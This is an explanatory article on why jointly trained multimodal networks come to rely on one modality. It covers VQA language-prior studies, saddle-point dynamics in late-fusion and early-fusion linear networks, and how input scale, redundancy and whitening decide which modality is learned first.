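# Why multimodal networks rely on the modality they learn first

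## What joint training on several inputs is, and how it can go wrong

Multimodal machine learning trains models on more than one kind of input, such as images and sound. Each kind of input is called a modality, which *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) defines as "the way in which something happens or is experienced". A single neural network trained on several modalities together often comes to rely on one of them, which is not always the most informative, and makes poor use of the rest.

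Audio-visual speech recognition, one of the oldest applications of multimodal learning, combines a sound recording with video of the speaker's lips. Its designers hoped the video would reduce errors in all conditions, but Baltrušaitis and colleagues report that it helped mainly when the sound was noisy. A network that makes little use of the video could therefore do well on clean recordings and fail only later, when there is background noise.

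### How two inputs become one prediction

Take a network that has to name the emotion in a short clip of an actor speaking. A stack of layers turns the sound into a list of numbers, its features, and another stack does the same for the video. Each stack is a branch (many papers say "encoder"). A final layer then gives every possible emotion a score:

score = W_sound · Φ_sound + W_video · Φ_video + b

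Here Φ_sound and Φ_video are the features from the two branches, W_sound and W_video are the final layer's weights, and b is a constant. Weights are the adjustable numbers in a network, and training searches for good values for them.

That search needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and averages minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability over the training examples. For a numerical target, it is often the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and target. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In joint training, both branches and the final layer learn from the same loss.

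Because the branches share a loss, one branch's success can slow the other's learning. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for a network like this one. Every update to a branch contains a common error signal, which for the right answer equals the probability the network gives it, minus one. With six emotions and an untrained network, that is about 1/6 − 1, or −0.83. If the sound branch raises the probability to 0.9, the signal shrinks to −0.1, and the video branch, if nothing else has changed, learns from that clip at about an eighth of the original speed. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the error stays large on clips where the sound points to the wrong emotion, and those clips keep training the video branch.

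Engineers also choose where to combine the modalities. The network above keeps them apart until the output, which is late fusion. Early fusion combines them at the first layer, so there are no separate branches. Intermediate fusion combines them at a middle layer, with some layers private to each modality before it and some shared layers after it. *Multimodal Methods for Analyzing Learning and Training Environments* (2024) reviewed 73 papers on teaching and training settings and counted 27 that fused at a middle stage, 8 that fused late and 3 that fused early. Papers use these labels inconsistently. Baltrušaitis and colleagues record "early fusion" as a name for concatenating the features of separate modalities, while other papers call much the same operation late fusion if it happens just before the prediction, so it is safer to check the layer at which a network combines its modalities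 than to rely on the label.

### Why more input should never hurt

A network with two inputs can always make the same predictions as a network with one. One branch can copy the single-input network, and the final layer's weights on the other branch can be set to zero. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) gave this argument in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* but found that the best single-input network was often more accurate than the network trained on several inputs. On a collection of human-action videos, for instance, accuracy was 72.6 per cent with the picture alone and 71.4 per cent with picture and sound.

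The argument is sound, but it proves only that such weights exist. Gradient descent may not reach them, and a network with a lower training loss can still do worse on new data.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual branches. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) froze branches that had been trained jointly or alone, then trained a new linear classifier on each branch's features. On VGG-Sound, a set of videos with sound, the picture branch scored 23.17 per cent after training alone and 15.56 after joint training with a simple linear fusion. The sound branch fell much less, from 45.15 to 43.44. On UCF101, a set of action videos, a branch for optical flow (the pattern of motion between frames) fell from 74.99 to 48.08, while the branch for the colour frames barely changed.

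Xu and colleagues found a milder version on CREMA-D, a set of emotion clips like those in the example above. Their joint network did better than either of its branches did on its own, but both branches did worse than the same branches trained separately, and the video branch lost more. In the sound-and-video comparison in *AIM* (2025), the sound branch kept about the same accuracy under joint training, and only the visual branch's accuracy dropped substantially. In these examples, joint training consistently hurts the weaker modality, but how much it hurts the stronger one varies.

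Joint training can still be the better choice. Du and colleagues found that, on certain VGG-Sound classes, a jointly trained network beat the averaged predictions of two separate networks, presumably because some useful features exist only in the combination of picture and sound.

### Answering questions without the picture

The best-known early cases came from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a photograph. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA* and released roughly 250,000 images with 750,000 questions. The models that researchers tested on it between 2016 and 2019 are long obsolete, as are their scores, but the design of the tests has lasted better.

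A model could answer many of that dataset's questions correctly without seeing the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 per cent. Part of the reason was that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they rarely asked about objects that weren't in it.

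Goyal and colleagues balanced the data so that models would need the picture to answer correctly. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found no such image for 22 per cent of questions. A model that ignores the picture must get at least one of each pair wrong. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, was trained on the old data and scored 60.36 per cent when tested on that data and 54.22 per cent on the balanced data. A question-only model fell from 48.21 to 41.40 per cent.

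Some of that drop may reflect harder pictures, because the paired images look alike by design. Comparing the study's simplest model with the question-only model is a better gauge of how much the image helps, since the two have nearly the same architecture apart from the image input. On the old data, adding the image raised accuracy by 6.2 points (from 48.21 to 54.40). With training and testing on the full balanced set, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points (from 43.01 to 51.62), so the better data increased the image's contribution by only about 2.4 points.

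In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) divided existing questions and pictures into new training and test sets. They grouped the questions by their opening words and answer, then put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test, so that the usual answer in training was no longer the usual one in the test. In one of the resulting datasets, "tennis" was the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, while "skiing" was the most common in the test. They called the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022) ran the same comparison on LXMERT, a newer model based on the language model BERT.

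| Model | Ordinary split (VQA v2), % | Changed answers (VQA-CP v2), % | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| LXMERT | 73.06 | 51.78 | Guo and colleagues |

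When the usual answers changed, the Stacked Attention Networks lost 27.06 points, exactly as many as the model that had no picture. The picture added nine points to their score both before and after the change, so they did use it, but using it did not reduce the loss. Neural Module Networks scored below them on the ordinary split and above them on the new one. Agrawal and colleagues also built a model that recognises what is in the image separately from working out which answers are plausible. It scored 31.30 per cent on VQA-CP v2, but on ordinary VQA v2 it fell behind the Stacked Attention Networks, 48.24 to 52.02.

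In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) changed the training process to discourage networks from answering from the question alone. In their standard example, nearly every banana in the training photographs is yellow, so a network can answer from the words "what color" and "bananas", and learning to find the fruit in the image would improve its answers very little. They added a temporary branch that received only the question and used its output to rescale the main model's answer scores. The rescaling cut the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, which reduced that example's influence on the weights, and raised the loss for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. They removed the branch after training. Accuracy rose from 38.46 to 47.11 per cent on VQA-CP v2 but fell from 63.10 to 61.16 per cent on the ordinary VQA v2 validation set.

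That small fall matters for how to read all these studies, because leaning on the question is a good policy when the test data resemble the training data. A model that does so has learned a regularity that breaks elsewhere, which is not obviously a failure to learn. How badly it breaks depends on how strong the regularity was. Guo and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour revealed the digit, then changed the colours in the test, and a standard image network's accuracy dropped from 99.02 to 40.19 per cent. In a similar test with objects in action videos, a video network lost under four points. More recently, *Tri-PvP* (2026) measures modality bias in language models that take in text, images and sound.

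### Several names for one complaint

Cadene and colleagues used "unimodal biases" to mean regularities in the data that let a model answer from one modality. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) say a network shows unimodal bias when it learns from different modalities at different times during joint training. The two senses are compatible enough to define unimodal bias as a multimodal network's reliance on one modality while it learns the others late or not at all.

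In "greedy learning", as Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) hypothesise in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, a network settles on whichever modality it can learn from fastest. For "modality competition", Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a simplified late-fusion network learns only the modalities that happen to correlate better with the random initial weights of their branches. In "modality laziness", described by Du and colleagues, learning stops too soon because easy features from either modality bring the training error to zero, leaving no error from which to learn the harder ones. Xu and colleagues prefer the term "multimodal imbalance", which describes the symptom without specifying a cause.

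These explanations suggest different remedies and different tests, though many papers list them as if they were synonyms. If the random starting weights determine which modality the network relies on, retraining from different weights should sometimes change the result. If learning speed determines it, and that speed depends on the data, the network should rely on the same modality nearly every time. If the problem is a regularity in the dataset, as with the bananas, a training procedure that favored no modality would still learn it. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites both greed and competition to explain why joint networks fall short, so the field has evidently not settled on one explanation.

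### Which modality is first, which is better, which is used

Asking three questions separately clears up much of the confusion: which modality the network learns first, which one predicts the target better, and which one the finished network uses.

A modality's predictive value is a property of the data, and one can estimate it by training a model on that modality alone, as in the question-only experiments. But Du and colleagues point out that in visual question answering the same photograph has different right answers for different questions, so the accuracy of an image-only model means little. To learn which modalities a finished network uses, one has to alter an input or change the test data, as was done in VQA-CP. Only a record of training can show which modality the network learned first. The visual question answering studies measured finished models, so they don't show whether a model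 relied on the question because it learned the question first or because the question was the better predictor.

A network can learn a less useful modality first. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes some modalities that are fitted quickly and risk overfitting, and others that are learned slowly and generalise better. In the linear networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, whose layers only multiply and add, the modality learned first can be the one that contributes less to the output, which they call superficial modality preference. These networks still learn both modalities if trained for long enough, so a bad order of learning does not by itself make the final network bad.

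A small example makes it possible to ask all three questions with actual numbers. Let each modality be a single reading, and let the target be

y = x_A + 3x_B

where x_A has a standard deviation of 2 and x_B a standard deviation of 1. Both average zero and, to begin with, they are uncorrelated. A linear late-fusion network has one branch for each reading and predicts w_A x_A + w_B x_B, where w_A and w_B are the overall multipliers that its layers produce. Both multipliers start near zero, and gradient descent lowers the mean squared error. The error vanishes only when w_A is 1 and w_B is 3. Modality A varies more widely, but each unit of modality B counts three times as much, and it isn't obvious from the formula which multiplier will grow first or whether it belongs to the better predictor.

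## Why training stalls after one modality: saddle points in the loss

A branch's weights can barely change even while the network's error is large. In a two-layer branch, the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so both layers learn slowly if their weights start near zero. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* shows that this alone can make a network stall after learning one modality. The example with target y = x_A + 3x_B fits the paper's simplest case, a two-layer linear network with small random starting weights.

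### The gradient equations

With one hidden unit in each branch, the late-fusion network has four weights:

prediction = v_A u_A x_A + v_B u_B x_B

Here u_A and u_B are the first-layer weights, and v_A and v_B are the output weights. The overall multipliers are w_A = v_A u_A and w_B = v_B u_B. The paper allows many hidden units per branch and inputs with many components, but one of each is enough to show the mechanism.

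Take half the mean squared error as the loss (the half cancels a factor of two in the derivatives). If the learning rate is small, the steps of gradient descent blend into a continuous motion, and the weights of branch A follow

τ du_A/dt = v_A E_A

τ dv_A/dt = u_A E_A

E_A = Σ_yxA − w_A Σ_A − w_B Σ_AB

Here t is training time, and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Σ_yxA is the input-output correlation of modality A, the average product of x_A and the target. Σ_A is the average of x_A squared, which equals the variance of x_A because x_A averages zero, and Σ_AB is the average product of the two inputs. E_A combines these three quantities into the average product of x_A and the remaining error, so it measures how much of that error modality A could still remove. Swapping A and B gives the equations for branch B.

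In the example, Σ_A is 4, Σ_B is 1 and Σ_AB is 0. The input-output correlations are the average of x_A(x_A + 3x_B), which is 4, and the average of x_B(x_A + 3x_B), which is 3. So E_A = 4 − 4w_A and E_B = 3 − w_B.

Suppose that u_A and v_A both start at 0.01. Changing u_A affects the prediction only through v_A, so the gradient for u_A is proportional to v_A. The speed of u_A is therefore 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, in units of 1/τ. The multiplier w_A changes even more slowly, at a speed of (u_A² + v_A²)E_A = 0.0008. In a model with no hidden layer, w_A is itself a weight, and its initial speed would be 4, which is 5,000 times as fast.

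If the two layers of the branch stay equal and the inputs are uncorrelated, the equations for u_A and v_A combine into one:

τ dw_A/dt = 2w_A(Σ_yxA − Σ_A w_A)

The multiplier grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows slowly at first. It reaches a speed of 2 when w_A is 0.5 and slows again as the error that A can remove shrinks, so its graph over time is S-shaped. If a branch's weights were all exactly zero, they would never change, however large the error.

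### Four sets of stationary points

Training stops wherever all four derivatives are zero. For branch A, this requires v_A E_A and u_A E_A to both be zero, so either both weights are zero or E_A is. The same is true of branch B, which gives four combinations.

| Stationary points | w_A | w_B | Mean squared error | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 13 | Saddle |
| Only A learned | 1 | 0 | 9 | Saddle |
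| Only B learned | 0 | 3 | 4 | Saddle |
| Both learned | 1 | 3 | 0 | Minimum |

Setting w_B = 0 in E_A = 0 gives the second row, w_A = Σ_yxA/Σ_A, or Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ for inputs with many components. This is the ordinary least-squares coefficient from regressing the target on modality A alone. Here it equals A's final value. If the inputs were correlated, it would generally differ, because A would pick up part of B's effect.

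Each row describes a set of weight settings, since u_A = 0.5 and v_A = 2 give the same multiplier as u_A = v_A = 1.

Written in terms of the multipliers, the example's loss is

loss = 2(1 − w_A)² + ½(3 − w_B)²

This is a bowl with one lowest point, and a model with no hidden layer would go straight to it. The other stationary points exist only because the network builds each multiplier as a product of two weights. Near the second row, with w_A at 1, the loss is roughly 4.5 − 3u_B v_B. Raising both u_B and v_B from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.03, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it by 0.03. Changing only one of them has no effect. A stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point. The same calculation shows that the third row is also a saddle point, with −4u_A v_A as the relevant term.

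By this definition, the point where all weights are zero is also a saddle, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one. The multimodal paper differs only in wording, calling it an unstable fixed point and reserving "saddle" for the two in the middle.

The middle points are saddles except when B can remove none of the error that A leaves behind. E_B is then zero at the A-only point, and training could stop there for good without losing anything.

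The A-only saddle is the copied single-input network from the argument that more input should never hurt, with the idle branch's first-layer weights also set to zero. So the same weights that prove a multimodal network can match a unimodal one also make its gradient zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proved a much more general version in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*: wherever training of a narrow network can stop, a wider network of the same type has a stationary point that makes the same predictions.

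The network eventually leaves the saddle, but it can take a long time to do so. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that in a linear network like this one, u² − v² stays constant within each pair of weights throughout training. When the input-output correlation is positive, only a pair that starts with exactly opposite values, u = −v, can converge to zero, and random starting weights have zero probability of meeting that condition exactly.

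### What appears in the training curve

A late-fusion network with small starting weights begins near the first saddle, so the loss hardly changes at first. Then the weights in one branch grow enough for the network to leave the saddle, and the loss drops sharply. In the example, branch A learns first because its input-output correlation is 4 and B's is 3. The mean squared error falls from 13 to about 9, then levels off again because B's weights are still tiny. This second plateau is the unimodal phase. The error drops to zero once B's weights are large enough to matter.

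The second plateau is much flatter when the weights start smaller. If all four weights start at 0.01, the exact solution gives w_B = 0.44 by the time w_A reaches 0.9. By then the error has fallen to about 6.6, passing 9 without levelling off. If the weights start at one millionth, w_B is only 0.005 at the same stage, and the error is 9.01.

The starting weights have to be this small because the two branches escape at similar rates. Near zero, A's weights grow like e^(4t/τ) and B's like e^(3t/τ), so while A's weights grow from a small value ε to about 1, B's grow from ε to about ε^(1/4). If ε is 0.01, B's weights reach about 0.32, which is too large to count as small. If ε is one millionth, they reach only about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding rule for fully connected two-layer linear networks, in which every input feeds every hidden unit. In their simulations, the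 plateaus shortened gradually as the starting weights increased, and the network passed farther from each saddle.

A loss curve without a plateau is therefore weak evidence that a network learned its modalities together. In the run that started from 0.01, branch A was 90 per cent finished when branch B was 15 per cent finished. Recording each branch's contribution during training would reveal this gap, which the loss curve alone does not show.

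### Why early fusion has no such pause

With early fusion, the two inputs share a single output weight, v:

prediction = v(u_A x_A + u_B x_B)

Its weights follow

τ du_A/dt = v E_A

τ du_B/dt = v E_B

τ dv/dt = u_A E_A + u_B E_B

If v is not zero, training can stop only where E_A and E_B are both zero, which means the network has learned both modalities. If v is zero, the network outputs zero, though some of these stationary points have nonzero first-layer weights whose effects cancel, such as u_A = 3 and u_B = −4 in the example. There is therefore no stationary point where the network has learned only one modality, unless the other could not reduce the error further.

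Suppose the early-fusion network is at the point where the late-fusion network paused, with v = 1, u_A = 1 and u_B = 0. Modality A can't reduce the error any further, but E_B is still 3. Because v already grew large while the network learned A, u_B and w_B both immediately start to change at a speed of 3. In late fusion, with both of B's weights at 0.01, w_B changes at a speed of only 0.0006 at the same point, because the output weight that grew while the network learned A is connected only to A.

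The early-fusion network never comes near that point anyway. From the start, u_A and u_B get their gradients through the same v, so they grow together in the ratio of the input-output correlations. In the example, the ratio of u_A to u_B is 4 to 3 at first, and the rest of training corrects it to 1 to 3. The first plateau remains because v also starts near zero.

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* simulates early-fusion and late-fusion networks on uncorrelated modalities. After its first plateau, the early-fusion network reaches the full solution in one quick transition, with the weights for both modalities rising almost together. The late-fusion network needs two transitions. In the first, the weights for one modality reach their final value, while the other modality's weights stay near zero until the second. A plot of the weights shows that the late-fusion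 network lingers at a saddle between these transitions, whereas the early-fusion network has no saddle on its path from the first plateau to the solution.

Networks with more layers and a later point of fusion have the same two middle saddles, although the length of the pause changes.

### Stage-like learning in linear networks

Researchers knew that the loss in linear networks could show long plateaus and sudden drops well before anyone applied the theory to multimodal networks. Saxe and colleagues studied a fully connected network with one hidden layer and several outputs. They assumed whitened inputs, which each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The table of correlations between inputs and outputs then splits into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and its strength is called its singular value.

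If the starting weights are suitably aligned, the network learns each pattern separately, along an S-shaped curve like that of w_A above, and learns stronger patterns sooner. In a test with 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features, linear networks with small random starting weights closely followed the predicted curves, even though those weights broke the alignment assumption.

When each modality is a single reading and the modalities are uncorrelated, a late-fusion network obeys the same equation, with each modality taking the place of a pattern. In a fully connected network, the data alone determine the patterns, so a stage can involve a mixture of inputs, whereas the separate branches of a late-fusion network force each modality's weights to escape from zero on their own.

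The result for early fusion is limited because the multimodal paper derived it for a single numerical output. With one output, the correlation table contains only one pattern, so the network learns in a single stage. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues explains this in terms of network size. One hidden unit is enough to fit any linear function with a single output, so there is no smaller, partial solution where training could stall. Several outputs can bring the stages back. If sound strongly determined one output and video weakly determined another, each modality would have its own pattern, and the theory predicts that even an early-fusion network would learn them one after the other. A classifier with six emotion scores has several outputs, so early fusion may not remove the delay there.

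Jacot and colleagues found that this behaviour depends on how fast the variance of the starting weights shrinks as the hidden layers widen. If the variance shrinks faster than one over the width, a wide network starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. If it shrinks more slowly, the network starts very close to a minimum and far from any saddle. In their four-layer simulations, the plateaus grew longer with width in the first case and disappeared in wide networks in the second. The whole theory therefore depends on small starting weights, and the unimodal phase occurs only when training starts that way.

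They also conjectured that a network starting close enough to zero passes through a sequence of saddles, adding one pattern each time, but they could prove only the move from the first saddle to the second. The proof holds with certainty for networks of two or three layers and with a probability of at least one half for deeper ones. Later moves are harder to prove because the network might arrive at a saddle from a direction that doesn't lead to the next escape. Random starting weights rule this out at the first saddle, but the weights are no longer random when the network reaches the second.

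This gap is closed for the two-input example. A network in which each input passes through its own pair of weights is called a diagonal linear network. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) derives the entire path of training for two layers in the limit of vanishing starting weights, including every saddle the network visits and the time of every jump. The proof does not need uncorrelated inputs. If several settings of the multipliers fit the data equally well, training ends at the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result to a broader class of two-layer networks, and to deeper ones with generic starting directions.

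Real branches have many inputs and hidden units, so they aren't diagonal. The multimodal theory still proves that the four sets of stationary points exist in this case, but its timing calculation is an approximation for small starting weights, checked by simulation.

The most recent proof, in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026), covers the whole of training for a fully connected two-layer network. It assumes whitened inputs, with one layer starting at exactly zero and the other at small random weights. During the first plateau, the network's weights turn towards the patterns in the data while its predictions stay near zero and the loss stays flat. The time this takes does not depend on how small the starting weights are. The loss falls later, after a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size, and the network learns the strongest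 patterns first.

With a limited number of patterns, training in that later phase moves from saddle to saddle, as conjectured. As the number of inputs, hidden units and outputs grows together, the separate drops in the loss merge into a smooth decline, though the network still learns the patterns in order of strength. Images and sound have many components, so the stepwise loss curve of the two-input example may be the exception in practice. The theorem doesn't cover that example, whose x_A has variance 4, or networks with separate branches.

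All these proofs assume that each training step computes the gradient from the full dataset. Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and this adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise doesn't make the network leave a saddle earlier or change the order of learning. In a six-layer linear network with five patterns to learn, the patterns appeared in the same descending order with and without the noise, but took longer to appear with it.

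## Calculating which modality is learned first, and whether it is the better predictor

How fast a branch's weights grow away from zero depends on the data, so one can calculate before training which modality a late-fusion network will learn first. In the example with target y = x_A + 3x_B, the network learns A first, although B is by far the better predictor.

### How fast each branch grows

While every weight is tiny, the remaining error is nearly the whole target, so E_A in the gradient equations is nearly equal to the input-output correlation Σ_yxA. If the two layers of branch A both start at a small size u0 and stay equal, each follows

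τ du_A/dt = Σ_yxA u_A

The solution is u_A = u0 e^(Σ_yxA t/τ), so the weights double at regular intervals. In the example, A's weights double every 0.17τ. B has the smaller correlation, so its weights double more slowly, every 0.23τ.

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* defines t_A as the time when A's multiplier reaches half its plateau value. Almost all of that time goes into growing from u0 to a size near 1, which gives

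t_A = τ‖Σ_yxA‖⁻¹ ln(1/u0)

For a single reading, ‖Σ_yxA‖ is the correlation without its sign. For a modality with many components, Σ_yxA is a list with one correlation per component, and ‖Σ_yxA‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula still works because the first-layer weights become proportional to that list during the plateau. The branch then acts as if it had one input, a weighted sum of its components. If the squares of the weights in that sum add up to 1, the sum's correlation with the target is ‖Σ_yxA‖.

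With u0 = 0.01, the formula and the exact solution both give a t_A of 1.15τ. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores the final multiplier, which is 1 for A. B's multiplier ends at 3, and for B training alone the formula gives 1.54τ, while the exact answer is 1.72τ. The relative error shrinks with smaller starting weights. With u0 at one millionth, the formula gives 4.61τ for B and the exact answer is 4.79τ.

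The modality with the larger ‖Σ_yx‖ is therefore learned first, provided that the two branches start at about the same size. In the example, B would have to start at u0^(3/4) to be learned at the same time as A. That is about three times A's starting size if A starts at 0.01, and about 32 times if A starts at one millionth. Random differences between the starting weights should therefore matter less when the weights are smaller, unless the two correlations are nearly equal.

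Pretraining can easily break this assumption, since a pretrained branch doesn't start near zero. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) analyses training in two stages. The state the branches reach in the first stage affects which modality dominates in the second.

The branches also need the same depth. When they have it, the larger correlation still comes first in deeper networks. For branches of unequal depth, each with more than two layers before fusion, the paper's timing formula implies that A comes first only if

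(L_A − 2) u0^(L_A) ‖Σ_yxA‖ > (L_B − 2) u0^(L_B) ‖Σ_yxB‖

where L_A and L_B are the numbers of layers in the branches. Suppose branch A in the example has four layers, branch B has three, and the weights start at 0.01. The left side is then 8 × 10⁻⁸ and the right side 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the network learns B first. A's correlation would have to exceed 150 to reverse this. A deep image branch next to a shallow sensor branch could start at a similar disadvantage, though a linear network with tiny weights exaggerates the effect.

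The choice of loss matters less. Training a binary classifier with the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy) instead of the squared error used above halves the gradient near zero. This slows both branches equally, so the order in which they learn stays the same.

### How much each modality predicts alone

A least-squares fit on modality A alone lowers the mean squared error by Σ_yxA²/Σ_A, or by Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_yxAᵀ when A has many components. This reduction measures how well A predicts the target on its own. In the example, the target variance is 13, and the reduction is 16/4 = 4 for A and 9/1 = 9 for B. These are also the drops in error at the A-only and B-only saddles.

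A network has a superficial preference for modality A when both of these hold:

‖Σ_yxA‖ > ‖Σ_yxB‖

Σ_yxB Σ_B⁻¹ Σ_yxBᵀ > Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_yxAᵀ

The upper line means that the network learns A first, and the lower line means that B predicts the target better. You can check both with a short calculation, without training the network, because every quantity in them is an average over the training data.

For two uncorrelated readings, Σ_yxA equals w_A σ_A², where w_A is now the final multiplier and σ_A is the standard deviation of x_A. The conditions become w_A σ_A² > w_B σ_B² and w_B² σ_B² > w_A² σ_A². If both multipliers are positive, they combine into

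σ_B²/σ_A² < w_A/w_B < σ_B/σ_A

In the example, 1/3 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so the preference for A is superficial. The paper calls σ_A and σ_B variances, but they are standard deviations in its formulas. A reader who entered the variances, 4 and 1, would get a range from 1/16 to 1/4 and conclude that the example has no superficial preference.

The table compares the running example with two datasets from the paper and with a rescaled version of the example.

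| Target | Variances of x_A and x_B | Input-output correlations of A and B | Squared error removed by A alone and B alone | Learned first | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_A + 3x_B (running example) | 4 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 9, of 13 | A | B |
| x_A + 4x_B (from the paper) | 9 and 1 | 9 and 4 | 9 and 16, of 25 | A | B |
| x_A + 3x_B (from the paper) | 16 and 1 | 16 and 3 | 16 and 9, of 25 | A | A |
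| 2x_A + 3x_B (running example, rescaled) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 9, of 13 | B | B |

Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, show the same effect in their own small late-fusion network. Its loss fell less when it learned its first modality than when it learned its second.

### Why the scale of the inputs decides the order

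In the rescaled row, a change of units causes the superficial preference. The data are the same as in the running example, but x_A is measured in units twice as large. Each reading of x_A is half as big, so doubling its weight gives the same best predictions, and A still removes 4 of the 13. But A's input-output correlation falls from 4 to 2, and the network now learns B first.

The ordinary correlation coefficient r, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on units, makes the reason explicit. If σ_y is the standard deviation of the target, then for a single reading

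Σ_yxA = r_A σ_A σ_y

predictive value alone = r_A² σ_y²

The growth rate depends on the scale of the input, σ_A, but the predictive value does not. In the running example, r is 0.55 for A and 0.83 for B. Multiplying each by the standard deviation of its input gives 1.11 for A and 0.83 for B, so A has the higher growth rate even though B is the better predictor.

Raw sensor data can differ in scale far more than this. *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (2025), which describes software for preparing measurements from nuclear fusion experiments, lists electron temperatures in thousands of electronvolts, magnetic fields in teslas or thousandths of a tesla, and particle densities above 10²⁰ per cubic metre. If a network were trained on the unscaled numbers, the units would almost certainly determine which measurement it learned first.

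Features from pretrained networks have no physical units, but *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that features from different encoders can still differ dramatically in scale and in the variance of each component. The modality with the largest numbers would then dominate the paper's measure of distance between examples. The paper therefore standardises every component to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then divides each modality's squared distance by its number of components.

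Standardising is enough to remove the superficial preference when a modality is a single reading, but not when it has many components, because many components can carry the same information.

### How redundancy imitates scale

Suppose the target has variance 1, and modality A consists of 16 standardised readings that are almost copies of one another, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the target. Modality B is one standardised reading with a correlation of 0.8. Then

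‖Σ_yxA‖ = √(16 × 0.3²) = 1.2

‖Σ_yxB‖ = 0.8

The network learns A first, even though the copies together explain only about 0.09 of the target's variance and B explains 0.64. Eight copies, with a norm of 0.85, would be enough for the network to learn A first.

Sixteen copies have the same effect as one large reading. Each copy has its own first-layer weight, and all 16 weights grow together. If each copy has a standard deviation of 1 and each weight is 1/4, the squared weights add up to 1, but the weighted sum of the copies has a standard deviation of 4. These numbers come from the formulas, not from an experiment. A similar situation is plausible in real data because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-copies.

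Dividing a modality by the square root of its number of components would correct this case, bringing A's norm down to 0.3. But the number of components doesn't measure how much they overlap, so the correction fails when they are not redundant. Ten uncorrelated readings, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the target, together explain 0.9 of its variance and have a norm of 0.95. Dividing by √10 reduces the norm to 0.3, so a single reading with a correlation of 0.31 would be learned first, even though it explains less than a tenth of the variance.

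### What whitening fixes and what it costs

Whitening each modality separately makes its components uncorrelated with variance 1, which turns Σ_A and Σ_B into identity matrices. The predictive value of A alone then reduces to ‖Σ_yxA‖². The two conditions for a superficial preference now read

‖Σ_yxA‖ > ‖Σ_yxB‖

‖Σ_yxB‖² > ‖Σ_yxA‖²

The two conditions contradict each other algebraically, so in this model the network always learns the better predictor first. This holds even if the modalities are correlated with each other. In the redundancy example, whitening reduces A's norm to 0.3, compared with 0.8 for B.

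Whitening turns the running example into the rescaled row of the table, where the correlations are 2 and 3, so the network still learns one modality before the other. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* does not assume whitened inputs, even though doing so would have allowed exact solutions, because real multimodal data is rarely whitened.

Whitening also has a drawback when there are few training examples. Whitening the 16 near-copies produces one useful component and 15 that scale up the tiny differences between copies to the same variance as the useful one. If those differences are pure noise, each of the 15 has a chance correlation with the target of around 1/√n in a sample of n examples. With 100 examples, these correlations have a combined norm of about √(15/100) = 0.39, more than the 0.3 from the real feature. The network still first learns the modality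 that fits the training data better, but part of that fit is noise. Once a modality has at least as many independent components as there are examples, it can fit any target perfectly, so its fit to the training data no longer shows whether it is the better predictor.

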